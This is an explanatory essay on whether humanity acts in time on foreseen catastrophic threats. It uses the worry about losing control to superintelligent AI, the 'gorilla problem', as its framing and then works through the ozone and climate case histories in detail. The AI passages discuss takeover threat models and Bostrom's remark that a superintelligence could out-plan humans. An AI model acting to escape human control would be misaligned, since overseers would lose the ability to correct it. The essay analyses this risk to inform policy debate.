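# Humanity's track record of acting on foreseen catastrophic threats

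## The claim that humans would see a threat coming, and how to test it

A foreseen threat is a danger that credible people describe publicly, with reasons, before it does its main harm. Examples include the thinning of the ozone layer, climate change, the nuclear arms race and the COVID-19 pandemic. People had years of warning about each, sometimes decades. They acted in time on some threats and late or hardly at all on others, and a few responses worked for a while and then failed.

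Some researchers fear that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves and lose control of them. A common answer is that humans, unlike other animals, would see such a threat coming and deal with it. We can test this claim against the record of how people have responded to past warnings.

### The gorilla problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave this fear a well-known name, the "gorilla problem", in *Human Compatible* (2019). The problem is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes machines of substantially greater intelligence. The name refers to the ancestors of modern gorillas, which accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans around ten million years ago. Humans became more intelligent than gorillas, and gorillas now have about as much future as humans allow them. The extreme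 case of a more intelligent machine is superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

Other writers call the same reasoning the second species argument. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* breaks it into three steps: humans control the world, at the expense of other animals, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities; if another "species" with better abilities appeared, humans would lose control of the future; and AI will be that species. It also lists objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but do not obviously dominate them. A calculator beats every human at sums. Human power may also owe more to the knowledge people store and pass on than to individual ability.

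Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, adds that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, yet have never controlled what happens to mice. He finds the argument suggestive but "far from airtight". Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that the gorilla comparison depicts helplessness without showing which abilities would put humans in that position.

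### The reply

The reply tested here does not depend on any of those objections, and someone who makes it can accept that a cleverer species may push a less clever one aside. The reply is that the gorillas' story would not repeat itself with humans, because the gorillas never had a chance to resist. Humans can foresee a threat, discuss it and organise to prevent it, and apes could do none of these things about the rise of the human lineage.

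Even people who worry about AI accept the premise about apes. A speaker in Big Think's *We Need to Create a Skynet that Shares Our Goals* said that gorillas could save their species only by ganging up against humans, which they cannot do. Edoardo Campanella of the Harvard Kennedy School wrote in the Taipei Times in 2024 that gorillas lack the historical perspective to regret losing out to humans, an excuse people will not have.

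Magnus Vinding's 2020 essay *Chimps, Humans, and AI* makes the fullest case for the human side of the comparison. He argues that raw brainpower is only part of the difference, since chimpanzees have better working memory than people. People stand apart because they can learn language, rely heavily on learning from one another, and cooperate closely within their groups. These abilities led to symbolic language and a technology that each generation improves. Vinding calls these "zero-to-one" differences because a species goes from having no physics to having physics only once, and everything after that is refinement. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson as saying that goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all. Humans can think abstractly, so they can reason about minds more capable than their own.

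That is a good argument that people could understand a threat from AI. Vinding does not argue that they would act on that understanding, and he says his points do not justify complacency.

A second difference between humans and gorillas also favours the reply. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build and empower AI. Russell concedes in Edge's *Defining Intelligence* that the analogy is not exact, because gorillas did not consciously design humans.

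In a 2015 remark that AI Impacts reproduces, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why the chimpanzees had not flicked humanity's off switch. He answered that humans "can anticipate threats and plan around them", and added that a superintelligent machine could do the same, and do it better. If he is right, human foresight matters most before such a machine exists. The sensible version of the claim that humans would see a threat coming is therefore that people would recognise the danger and act on it while they were still the best planners.

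### From having the ability to using it

Comparing humans with apes can show that humans are able to foresee threats and organise against them, but not how often they do so before it is too late. Most adults in rich countries know they will grow old, yet many reach retirement with almost no savings. Carlsmith makes the same distinction in a footnote, where he calls it "a substantially further question" whether human control over the building of AI will be adequate. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, argues that consistent worldwide rules for AI will take more coherence and foresight than people have shown over climate change. Reasoning about brains or language cannot settle how often people turn foresight into timely action, and the closest thing to evidence is how they responded to past warnings.

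The claim that "humans would see it coming and respond" also combines at least five separate steps: detecting a threat, believing the warning, agreeing on a response, carrying it out, and keeping it up.

Threats are harder to detect in advance than they seem in hindsight. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Nazi Germany, read the report in *The Times* the next morning and then, on a walk, thought of the neutron-induced chain reaction, the process behind both the reactor and the bomb. Russell tells the story as a warning against betting that scientists will fail. It also shows that a correct prediction may not help others prepare, because Szilard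 kept his idea in a secret patent, filed the following year.

Then people with the power to act have to believe the warning. Russell jokes about a superior alien civilisation that e-mails humanity to say it will arrive in thirty to fifty years and gets an out-of-office reply. Russell's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* collects reasons that AI researchers have given for dismissing the danger. One is that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. By that reasoning, nobody could ever believe a warning about an unprecedented disaster, which is the kind of disaster where a warning is most useful.

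Even when people all believe a warning, each may wait for someone else to act. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted, but each gains by leaving the work to others. For example, flatmates may all want a clean kitchen but each leave the washing-up to somebody else. Russell sees the heads of AI companies in the same position. In *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* (2026), Nathan Gardels reports Russell's view that if a chief executive held back alone, the investors would fire them, the company would go out of business, and no good would come of it. Russell adds that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said they want to stop but will do so only if everyone else does.

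Parties to an agreement also need verification, a way to check that the others are keeping it. In 2019 Russell doubted that a ban on general-purpose AI could be verified, since much of the progress happened on whiteboards around the world and nobody knew in advance which equations to forbid. That objection has weakened. By the time Russell discussed the field's momentum in *AI* (2024), people were talking about trillion-dollar investments in data centres, which are much easier to find than equations.

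Carrying out a response means finding money, writing rules and overcoming opposition from those who profit from the danger. Russell estimated the value of human-level AI at thousands of trillions of dollars and expected a philosopher's objections to have little effect against that much money. A fictional society does carry out a response in Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, which Russell discusses at length. Some citizens become convinced that machines will one day rule them, win a terrible civil war over the question, and ban mechanical devices. The ban lasts, and the Erewhonians keep the last remnants of machinery in museums, where they look at them much as an English antiquarian looks at flint arrowheads.

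Societies have to keep up a response after the fear has faded. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that the "culture of safety in advanced societies" will take care of the serious risks of AI. Russell answers that such a culture, when it works, consists of people pointing out possible failures and finding ways to prevent them, so it can't be a reason for them to stop. A treaty or a safety budget also lasts only as long as someone keeps defending it.

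Failure at one step can undo success at the others. If, for illustration, people managed each of the five steps 80% of the time, independently of the others, they would get through all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, the steps affect one another. A visible disaster can lead people to believe in the threat and agree on a response within weeks, and a cheap way of removing the danger makes it easier to agree and to deliver.

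### Five questions for every case

Past cases differ so much in their subject matter that a comparison needs fixed points. Five questions supply them:

1. When was the first credible warning?
2. When was the first binding action?
3. Was harm visible by then?
4. Was the action enough?
5. Did it last?

A warning is credible, for this purpose, if someone with relevant knowledge made it in public and gave reasons that others could examine. A vague prophecy does not qualify, even if it came true. The lead time is the number of years from the first credible warning to the harm, or to the point after which action comes too late. For example, if a family learns in August that its boiler is about to fail, the lead time runs from then until the first frost.

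Whether a lead time is long depends on how long it takes to prepare a defence. Russell asks what people would do if astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069. If a defence took thirty years to develop and launch, work would have to begin by 2039. But nobody would know whether it would take ten years or forty, so the only safe course would be to start at once. In the interview that Gardels reports, he applies the same reasoning to AI. He argues that before people lose control of AI, there is an earlier moment, much harder to notice, when the time left becomes shorter than the time a solution would take. Russell says most of the people he talks to think this moment has already passed.

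Binding action means a law, treaty or enforceable rule that obliges people to do something or to stop. Speeches, research programmes and voluntary pledges produced most of the progress in some cases, but the people who make them can drop them without penalty. The time between the first warning and the first binding rule roughly measures how long it took people to believe the warning and agree on a response.

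Preventive action comes before harm is visible, as when a driver replaces worn brake pads on a mechanic's advice. Reactive action comes once the harm is under way or plainly imminent, as when the driver replaces them after sliding into a wall. The claim about AI depends on this distinction more than on any other. A reactive response may be good enough when damage builds slowly and people can repair it, but it is worthless when the first full-scale instance of the harm is also the last. According to Gardels, one AI chief executive told Russell that governments would not step in effectively until after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and that he regarded this as the best case. He was predicting a reactive response and hoping that the first disaster would be survivable.

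Whether action was enough is judged against the danger itself, which is a stricter standard than whether negotiators got all that politics would allow. A good outcome doesn't prove that the action was enough, because it may have been luck. A town that builds no flood wall and then has ten dry years may still have needed one. Whether the action lasted is a separate question, because treaties expire, budgets shrink, and people stop enforcing rules once they forget the danger.

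### The seven cases

The evidence comes from seven cases: ozone depletion; climate change; the 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control; the treaties that limited nuclear arsenals; biologists' pause in the mid-1970s on recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from different organisms; the search for asteroids that could strike the Earth; and pandemic preparation before COVID-19. In each case, credible people warned of possible global harm, and an adequate response needed many governments or laboratories to act. The dates and decisions are well documented. The cases also cover different kinds of danger, including industrial pollution, weapons, an experimental technique and two natural hazards. Several of them already appear in arguments about AI. For example, a public statement of May 2023, which Campanella quotes in the Taipei Times, placed the risk of extinction from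 AI alongside "pandemics and nuclear war".

The seven cases are not a random sample. All are famous, two concern the same weapons, and warnings that turned out to be false, or that someone dealt with quietly, were unlikely to make the list. We therefore can't use the success rate among the seven to estimate how likely people are to act on the next warning. The cases are better evidence of where responses fail and of the conditions under which people have completed all five steps.

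## Ozone depletion and the Montreal Protocol

Humanity came closest to completing all five steps in its response to ozone depletion. In 1974 two chemists warned that a widely used family of industrial gases would thin the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. By 1996 rich countries had almost entirely stopped making those gases, and the layer is now slowly recovering. People who expect humanity to cope with new dangers can cite this episode, so it matters how the success came about and how much of it came early.

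### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs the ultraviolet-B radiation that causes sunburn and skin cancer.

In the late 1920s, chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. Refrigerators at the time used gases that were toxic or flammable, and CFCs are neither. Manufacturers later used CFCs to propel deodorant from spray cans, expand plastic foam and clean circuit boards.

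The stability that makes CFCs safe in a kitchen makes them dangerous higher up. Hardly anything in the lower atmosphere reacts with them and rain does not wash them out, so they drift about until air currents lift them into the stratosphere. CFC-11 survives for about fifty years on average, and CFC-12 for about a hundred. High in the stratosphere they meet short-wave ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground, and it knocks a chlorine atom off the molecule. Two reactions follow:

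Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, forming chlorine monoxide (ClO) and leaving ordinary oxygen. In the second, the ClO reacts with a free oxygen atom to form more ordinary oxygen, which frees the chlorine to start again. The net effect is O₃ + O → 2 O₂. The cycle stops when the chlorine combines with other gases into a harmless "reservoir" such as hydrogen chloride, though it can be released and resume the cycle. By the usual estimate, one chlorine atom can destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, which is why a few parts per billion of chlorine do serious damage.

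Ozone destruction over Antarctica involves an extra step that nobody foresaw in 1974. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex isolates the air over the continent, and that air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reservoir gases react on the cloud particles and release chlorine in a form that spring sunlight splits into atoms. The UN's Ozone Secretariat explains that these clouds amplify the destruction. This produces the ozone hole, a severe thinning of the ozone layer that opens every southern spring and later closes.

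### The warning and the first bans

In the early 1970s James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented an extremely sensitive detector, found CFC-11 in the air along the length of the Atlantic. He thought it would be useful for tracing winds and wrote in 1973 that it posed "no conceivable hazard". Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gas would end up. In June 1974 they published their answer in *Nature*, describing a cycle in which chlorine from the gas destroys ozone. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but the warning was credible because other chemists could check every step.

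In September 1976, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences largely agreed that CFCs would deplete the ozone layer. It estimated that continued releases at the 1973 rate would eventually remove about 7% of the ozone, with a plausible range from 2% to 20%. The committee advised the government to wait up to two years before regulating, but federal agencies announced their plans within weeks, and in March 1978 they banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps.

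Regulating CFCs in American spray cans was relatively easy. Spray cans accounted for about half of the country's CFC use, other propellants cost less, and many shoppers had already switched to roll-ons and pumps. The European Community, whose members made more CFCs than the United States, agreed in 1980 only to cut aerosol use by 30% and cap production capacity. The cap was far enough above actual output to let production grow.

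Then progress stalled. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested limiting all uses of CFCs, including refrigeration and foam, but the incoming Reagan administration dropped the idea. The science also began to seem less alarming. The Academy raised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to about 16% in 1979, then lowered it to between 5% and 9% in 1982 and to between 2% and 4% in 1984. DuPont, the largest producer, wound down its research into substitutes around 1980. World CFC output, which had fallen since the mid-1970s, started rising again in about 1982. A government that had waited ten years after the warning for the forecasts to settle would have found that they supported little action.

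### From Vienna to Montreal

In March 1985 twenty countries and the European Community signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research and continue talks, but did not agree to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted others to adopt the aerosol bans they already had, while the Europeans had wanted others to adopt their existing cap on production capacity.

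Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No modeller had predicted such a loss. For the next two years scientists argued over whether the cause was chlorine, a shift in the winds or the solar cycle.

Negotiators resumed work in December 1986. The US delegation wanted a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%, while the European Community wanted little more than the freeze. They agreed on a 50% cut, a figure based more on bargaining than on chemistry. On 16 September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer.

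Scientists announced proof of what caused the Antarctic ozone hole on 30 September 1987, two weeks too late to influence the Montreal negotiators. That month, NASA had been flying a converted spy plane from southern Chile into the polar vortex, and its instruments recorded ozone falling steeply just where chlorine monoxide rose.

### Why the 1987 cuts fell short

The original treaty applied to five CFCs and three halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Two later meetings, in London and Copenhagen, rewrote the timetable for rich countries:

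| Agreement | CFC cuts, from 1986 levels | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze in 1989, 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 | Freeze in 1992 |
| London, 1990 | 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 | 100% by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% by 1994, 100% by 1996 | 100% by 1994 |

Under the Montreal Protocol's original 1987 terms, countries would have halved their use of CFCs by 1998, but CFCs last so long that they would still have accumulated in the atmosphere. CFC-12 survives for about a century, so roughly 1% of it disappears each year. By the mid-1980s, that 1% equaled about a fifth of what people were releasing annually. Holding CFC-12 steady would therefore have required cutting releases by about four-fifths, and EPA analysts estimated that the main CFCs together needed an 85% cut.

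The exemption for poorer countries made the shortfall worse. They could delay the cuts for ten years and meanwhile raise their use to 0.3 kilograms per person. With nearly four billion people, they could in principle have used more than 1.1 million tonnes a year, about as much as the whole world produced in 1986. They were very unlikely to reach that level in ten years, but the treaty allowed them to increase their use enough to offset much of the reduction in rich countries.

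The Protocol that people celebrate is the version revised in 1990 and 1992. Before those revisions, in March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group convened by NASA, reported that ozone had also thinned over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. The hole was a warning shot, a smaller disaster that shows a larger danger is real. Governments agreed to a full phase-out only after scientists had explained the hole.

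### What made the treaty work

The 1987 treaty was weak, but its drafters expected to revise it and included a way to strengthen it. It required expert panels to review the science and available technology at least every four years from 1990. A two-thirds majority of the parties could then tighten the limits on chemicals already listed, and the new limits bound all parties without new ratification. Countries could therefore sign in 1987 without agreeing on how far the limits should eventually go.

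Few companies had to change. The United States and the European Community made about three-quarters of the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas fossil fuels power most of the world economy.

Substitutes for CFCs were less ready than people tend to remember. Spray-can propellants were easy to replace, but nobody was selling an equivalent for car air conditioners or cleaning electronics. DuPont said in 1986 that it could have alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Once the treaty guaranteed that market, engineers moved quickly. By early 1988 the telephone company AT&T was promoting a solvent derived partly from orange peel for a cleaning job that manufacturers had thought needed CFCs.

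The protocol's trade rules dealt with the collective action problem, in which a country might stay outside and hope to sell cheap CFCs while its rivals paid to switch to substitutes. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, had to stop selling to them by 1993, and later stopped importing goods from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that these restrictions changed countries' incentives, so that once enough had joined, the rest were better off joining too.

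China and India still held back on grounds of fairness, since rich countries had caused nearly all the damage. In London in 1990, governments created the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. It started with $160 million for three years and a promise of $80 million more if China and India joined the protocol. Both had joined by the end of 1992, and poorer countries stopped producing CFCs by 2010.

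The United States also had unusually good reasons to act, even alone. In 1988 the EPA estimated that the 1987 treaty would bring the country benefits worth $3,575 billion at a cost of $21 billion in 1985 dollars, a ratio of about 170 to 1. If the United States made the same cuts and no other country followed, the EPA still expected benefits of $1,363 billion, or 65 to 1. Most of the benefit was the value the agency placed on preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so the figures depended heavily on how it valued future lives. But even if the EPA overestimated the treaty's benefits tenfold, they would still have been 17 times the cost.

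### Science, the public and industry

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, before the science was settled and when public pressure was weaker than popular accounts suggest. The Academy's latest estimate of long-run ozone loss was near its lowest ever, and experts were still disputing the cause of the ozone hole. Public pressure in the United States had peaked in the mid-1970s, over spray cans, and most Europeans showed little interest until after the treaty. American opinion mattered in 1987 mainly because it constrained opponents of the talks. In May, newspapers reported that Interior Secretary Donald Hodel favoured hats and sunglasses over a treaty, and the ridicule that followed weakened his side.

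Historians disagree about what drove the agreement. Richard Benedick, who led the US delegation, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the Antarctic ozone hole played no part in the talks because delegates set aside a phenomenon nobody could explain. On his account, the treaty was preventive because they acted on a theory before anyone could see the harm. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin replied that delegates still had the hole in mind even though they kept it off the agenda, and that it made arguments for caution persuasive when the forecasts alone did not. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more weight to a large international assessment from 1986, which brought together scientists whose separate national reports governments had been quoting against one another. The assessment indicated that continued growth in CFCs would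 cause serious ozone losses.

Litfin's argument is difficult to test because it concerns an influence that nobody recorded. Both it and Parson's assessment help to explain why a proposal that failed in early 1985 succeeded thirty months later, and both may be right. Neither can establish whether governments would have signed in 1987 without the ozone hole.

DuPont's motives are just as contested. In 1975 the company advertised that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed them to be a health hazard, then spent a decade disputing the evidence. In September 1986 it announced its support for an international limit. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that this was a commercial strategy. An environmental group had sued the EPA to make it regulate CFCs, so DuPont faced American rules that its foreign competitors might escape, and a worldwide phase-out would move customers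 to more expensive products in which it led.

That explains the shift of 1986 better than what DuPont did in 1988. On 4 March, its chief executive, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Twenty days later, after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported, the company announced that it would give up CFCs altogether. If DuPont had been planning all along to profit from a phase-out, it is unlikely to have argued against one three weeks earlier. Self-interest probably made it easier for the company to accept the evidence when it came.

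### The world avoided

Atmospheric scientists have modelled what would have happened without the treaty. In the best-known study, from 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues assumed that production of ozone-destroying chemicals grew by 3% a year. In their simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065, and the midday summer sun in Washington would have burned skin in about five minutes. In 2021, Paul Young and colleagues published a model that included the effects on plants. In it, the world was about 2.5°C warmer by 2100, on top of other warming, because damaged vegetation absorbed less carbon dioxide and because CFCs are themselves powerful greenhouse gases.

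These studies measure the danger well, but they are a poor guide to how much the Montreal Protocol achieved. In their scenarios, production of ozone-depleting chemicals keeps rising for decades even as crops fail and people get sunburned. Real governments would surely have acted by the 2020s. It would be fairer to compare the protocol with a later and more painful treaty, though we can only guess at the difference.

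Luck also played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, said in his Nobel lecture that industry could have built its products around bromine instead of chlorine. Bromine destroys far more ozone per atom, so he said the world would then have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

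### Cheating, a loophole and a slow recovery

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and colleagues reported that CFC-11 was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Reporters and campaigners soon found foam manufacturers in China who were using CFC-11 because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level.

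The cheating went on for about five years and stopped soon after scientists exposed it. The episode is usually described as a success for verification, but scientists traced some of the emissions partly because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind, and they never found the source of the rest. At their annual meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed new stations for the regions that lack them and measures against illegal trade, but according to the Ozone Secretariat they could not agree on either. They also considered another unexplained gap, between the reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the treaty now covers.

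A larger threat to recovery is the protocol's exemption for CFCs and similar chemicals that manufacturers use up as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. The drafters allowed it because they assumed that only 0.5% would leak and that demand would shrink. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that leaks at current rates will delay recovery by about seven years, with a range of six to eleven. The parties postponed a decision on feedstocks at their meeting in November 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations.

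Funding is also tighter than it was. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported during the Kigali talks that expert advisers estimated the Multilateral Fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. Governments settled on $695 million, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. Most of the remaining work concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which countries agreed in 2016 to phase down. These substitutes do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate.

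The ozone layer is recovering, though weather obscures the trend from year to year. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the World Meteorological Organization's bulletin (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong polar vortex kept the air cold. Newman estimates that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at the peak levels they reached around 2000 (NOAA, 2026). To separate recovery from the effects of weather, *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) compared ozone changes at each height and in each month with the pattern that falling CFC levels should produce, and found that pattern in the observations.

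The ozone layer will have fully recovered when it returns to 1980 levels. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the UN's 2022 scientific assessment, which projects that, if current policies hold, this will happen by around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 for the Arctic and 2066 for the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next assessment is out, and NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists the full report for the end of 2026.

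### The five questions

1. **When was the first credible warning?** Molina and Rowland published theirs in June 1974.
2. **When was the first binding action?** The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, four years after the warning. Governments took thirteen years to sign an international treaty with binding cuts, and it came into force in 1989.
3. **Was harm visible by then?** It was not in 1978. In 1987 everyone could see the hole, but nobody had proved its cause. When governments agreed to the full phase-out in 1990, they had the proof and knew that ozone was thinning over populated regions too. The first, inadequate steps were preventive, and the adequate one was largely reactive.
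4. **Was the action enough?** The cuts of 1987 were not. Those of 1990 and 1992 were enough to let the layer heal, though about eighty years will have passed between the discovery of the hole and its expected end. People could afford to strengthen the treaty late because the damage built up slowly and the atmosphere repairs itself once the chlorine declines.
5. **Did it last?** It has so far. Every country has joined, and the parties have phased out 99.5% of the chemicals that the treaty was meant to eliminate. Whether the layer recovers on time now depends on how they deal with feedstocks and on whether anyone keeps measuring the air.

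## Climate change since the first official warnings

American scientists officially warned their government about climate change in 1965, nine years before Molina and Rowland published their paper on CFCs. Diplomats later took the same approach as they had for ozone, agreeing first on a loose framework convention and a few years later on binding cuts, but it has worked far less well for climate. CFC production has almost stopped, while people are on course to release a record 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026 from burning fuel, making cement and clearing land, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*.

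### From a calculation to a warning

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat that the ground sends back towards space, so adding more of it warms the surface. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated the size of this effect in 1896, while trying to explain the ice ages. After about a year of arithmetic by hand, he concluded that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6°C. He did not mean this as a warning, because he thought people would need some 3,000 years to raise the level by half, and he later wrote that cold countries would benefit.

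By 1965 Charles Keeling, a chemist who had been measuring carbon dioxide in the air on a Hawaiian volcano since 1958, had shown that the level was rising every year. That November, President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, with an appendix on carbon dioxide by Keeling, the oceanographer Roger Revelle and three others. They expected the level to rise about 25% by 2000, and said this might be enough to produce "measurable and perhaps marked changes in climate". The actual rise was about 16%. The only remedy they discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans, at a cost of perhaps $500 million a year, and they did not suggest burning less fuel.

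In 1979 the White House asked the National Academy of Sciences whether the models behind such forecasts were sound. Jule Charney, a meteorologist at MIT, led the review. His group had results from two modelling teams, one projecting about 2°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide and the other about 4°C. The group allowed half a degree of error on either side and estimated a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, with 3°C as the most likely value. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, still gave 3°C as its best estimate in 2021, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

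Each doubling adds roughly the same amount of warming, so a simple formula turns Charney's number into a forecast:

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Here S is the warming per doubling, C the present concentration and C₀ the pre-industrial one. The Global Carbon Project expects the 2026 concentration to be 54% above the pre-industrial level. Since log₂(1.54) is about 0.62, Charney's best estimate implies about 1.9°C of eventual warming from carbon dioxide alone, and his range implies 0.9 to 2.8°C. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C so far. The comparison is rough, because other pollutants also warm or cool the planet and the oceans take centuries to warm fully. Verner Suomi warned in the foreword to Charney's report that, because of this delay, "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late."

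Politicians and the public paid little attention until 23 June 1988, when James Hansen of NASA told a Senate committee during a heatwave that he was 99% sure the recent warming was not a natural fluctuation. Governments set up the IPCC later that year.

### How good the forecasts were

Hansen also showed the senators three forecasts, each with a different assumption about future emissions. In the middle one, the world warmed about 50% faster than it actually has. His model was somewhat too sensitive to greenhouse gases, but emissions of methane and CFCs also turned out lower than he had assumed, partly because the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs.

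Climate forecasts depend on predictions of how much people will emit and how the climate will respond, and only errors in the second reflect flaws in the physics. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 forecasts published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 agreed with the temperatures that followed. After they corrected for actual emissions, 14 did.

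Between 1977 and 2003, scientists at the oil company Exxon made or reproduced projections of global warming, which Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes tested in a 2023 paper in *Science*. On average, the scientists expected warming of 0.20°C per decade. Depending on the method of comparison, between 63% and 83% of the projections matched what happened, which made them at least as accurate as those of academic and government modellers. Exxon's scientists also predicted, roughly correctly, that human-caused warming would be detectable by about 2000.

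In October 1997, two months before the Kyoto conference, Exxon's chief executive, Lee Raymond, told an oil congress in Beijing that the Earth was cooler than it had been twenty years earlier. He added that waiting another twenty years to act would hardly affect mid-21st-century temperatures. ExxonMobil maintains that its critics misinterpret its documents. The study is strong evidence that the company's leaders could have known better, but it does not show that they were hiding a discovery, because their scientists' forecasts resembled published ones and governments had been able to read the Charney report since 1979.

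People therefore detected this threat early and forecast it well. Whatever went wrong happened later, when they had to believe the forecasts, agree on a response and carry it out.

### From Rio to Paris

The table lists the main treaties alongside carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement, and the concentration of the gas in the air. The figures for 2026 are the Global Carbon Project's projections, and the earlier ones are rounded.

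| Year | Event | Emissions (billion tonnes a year) | Concentration (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Report to President Johnson | 11 | 320 |
| 1992 | UN convention | 22–23 | 356 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | 24 | 364 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 35 | 401 |
| 2026 | Latest year | 38.2 | 427.7 |

Emissions have grown by about 70% since the first climate treaty. They rose by roughly 2% a year between the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, and have risen by about 0.7% a year since.

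In the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, signed at Rio de Janeiro in June 1992, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate. Rich countries said they would aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. This target was not binding because President George H. W. Bush's negotiators had refused to accept one that was.

The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for industrialised countries, which agreed to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012. Individual targets included cuts of 8% for the European Union, 7% for the United States and 6% for Japan. Developing countries had no targets, because rich countries had caused most of the problem. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted them. President Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify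 it, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. China, which had no target, became the largest emitter in about 2006.

Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was also easy to avoid. A country that fell short was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, with a further 30% added, but it could refuse a target for that period or leave the protocol. Canada left in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target. Barrett, the economist who credits the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions with persuading countries to join, argues that Kyoto failed because it had nothing comparable. The countries that retained their targets did meet them as a group, though much of the reduction came from the collapse of Soviet industry after 1990, before any country had signed.

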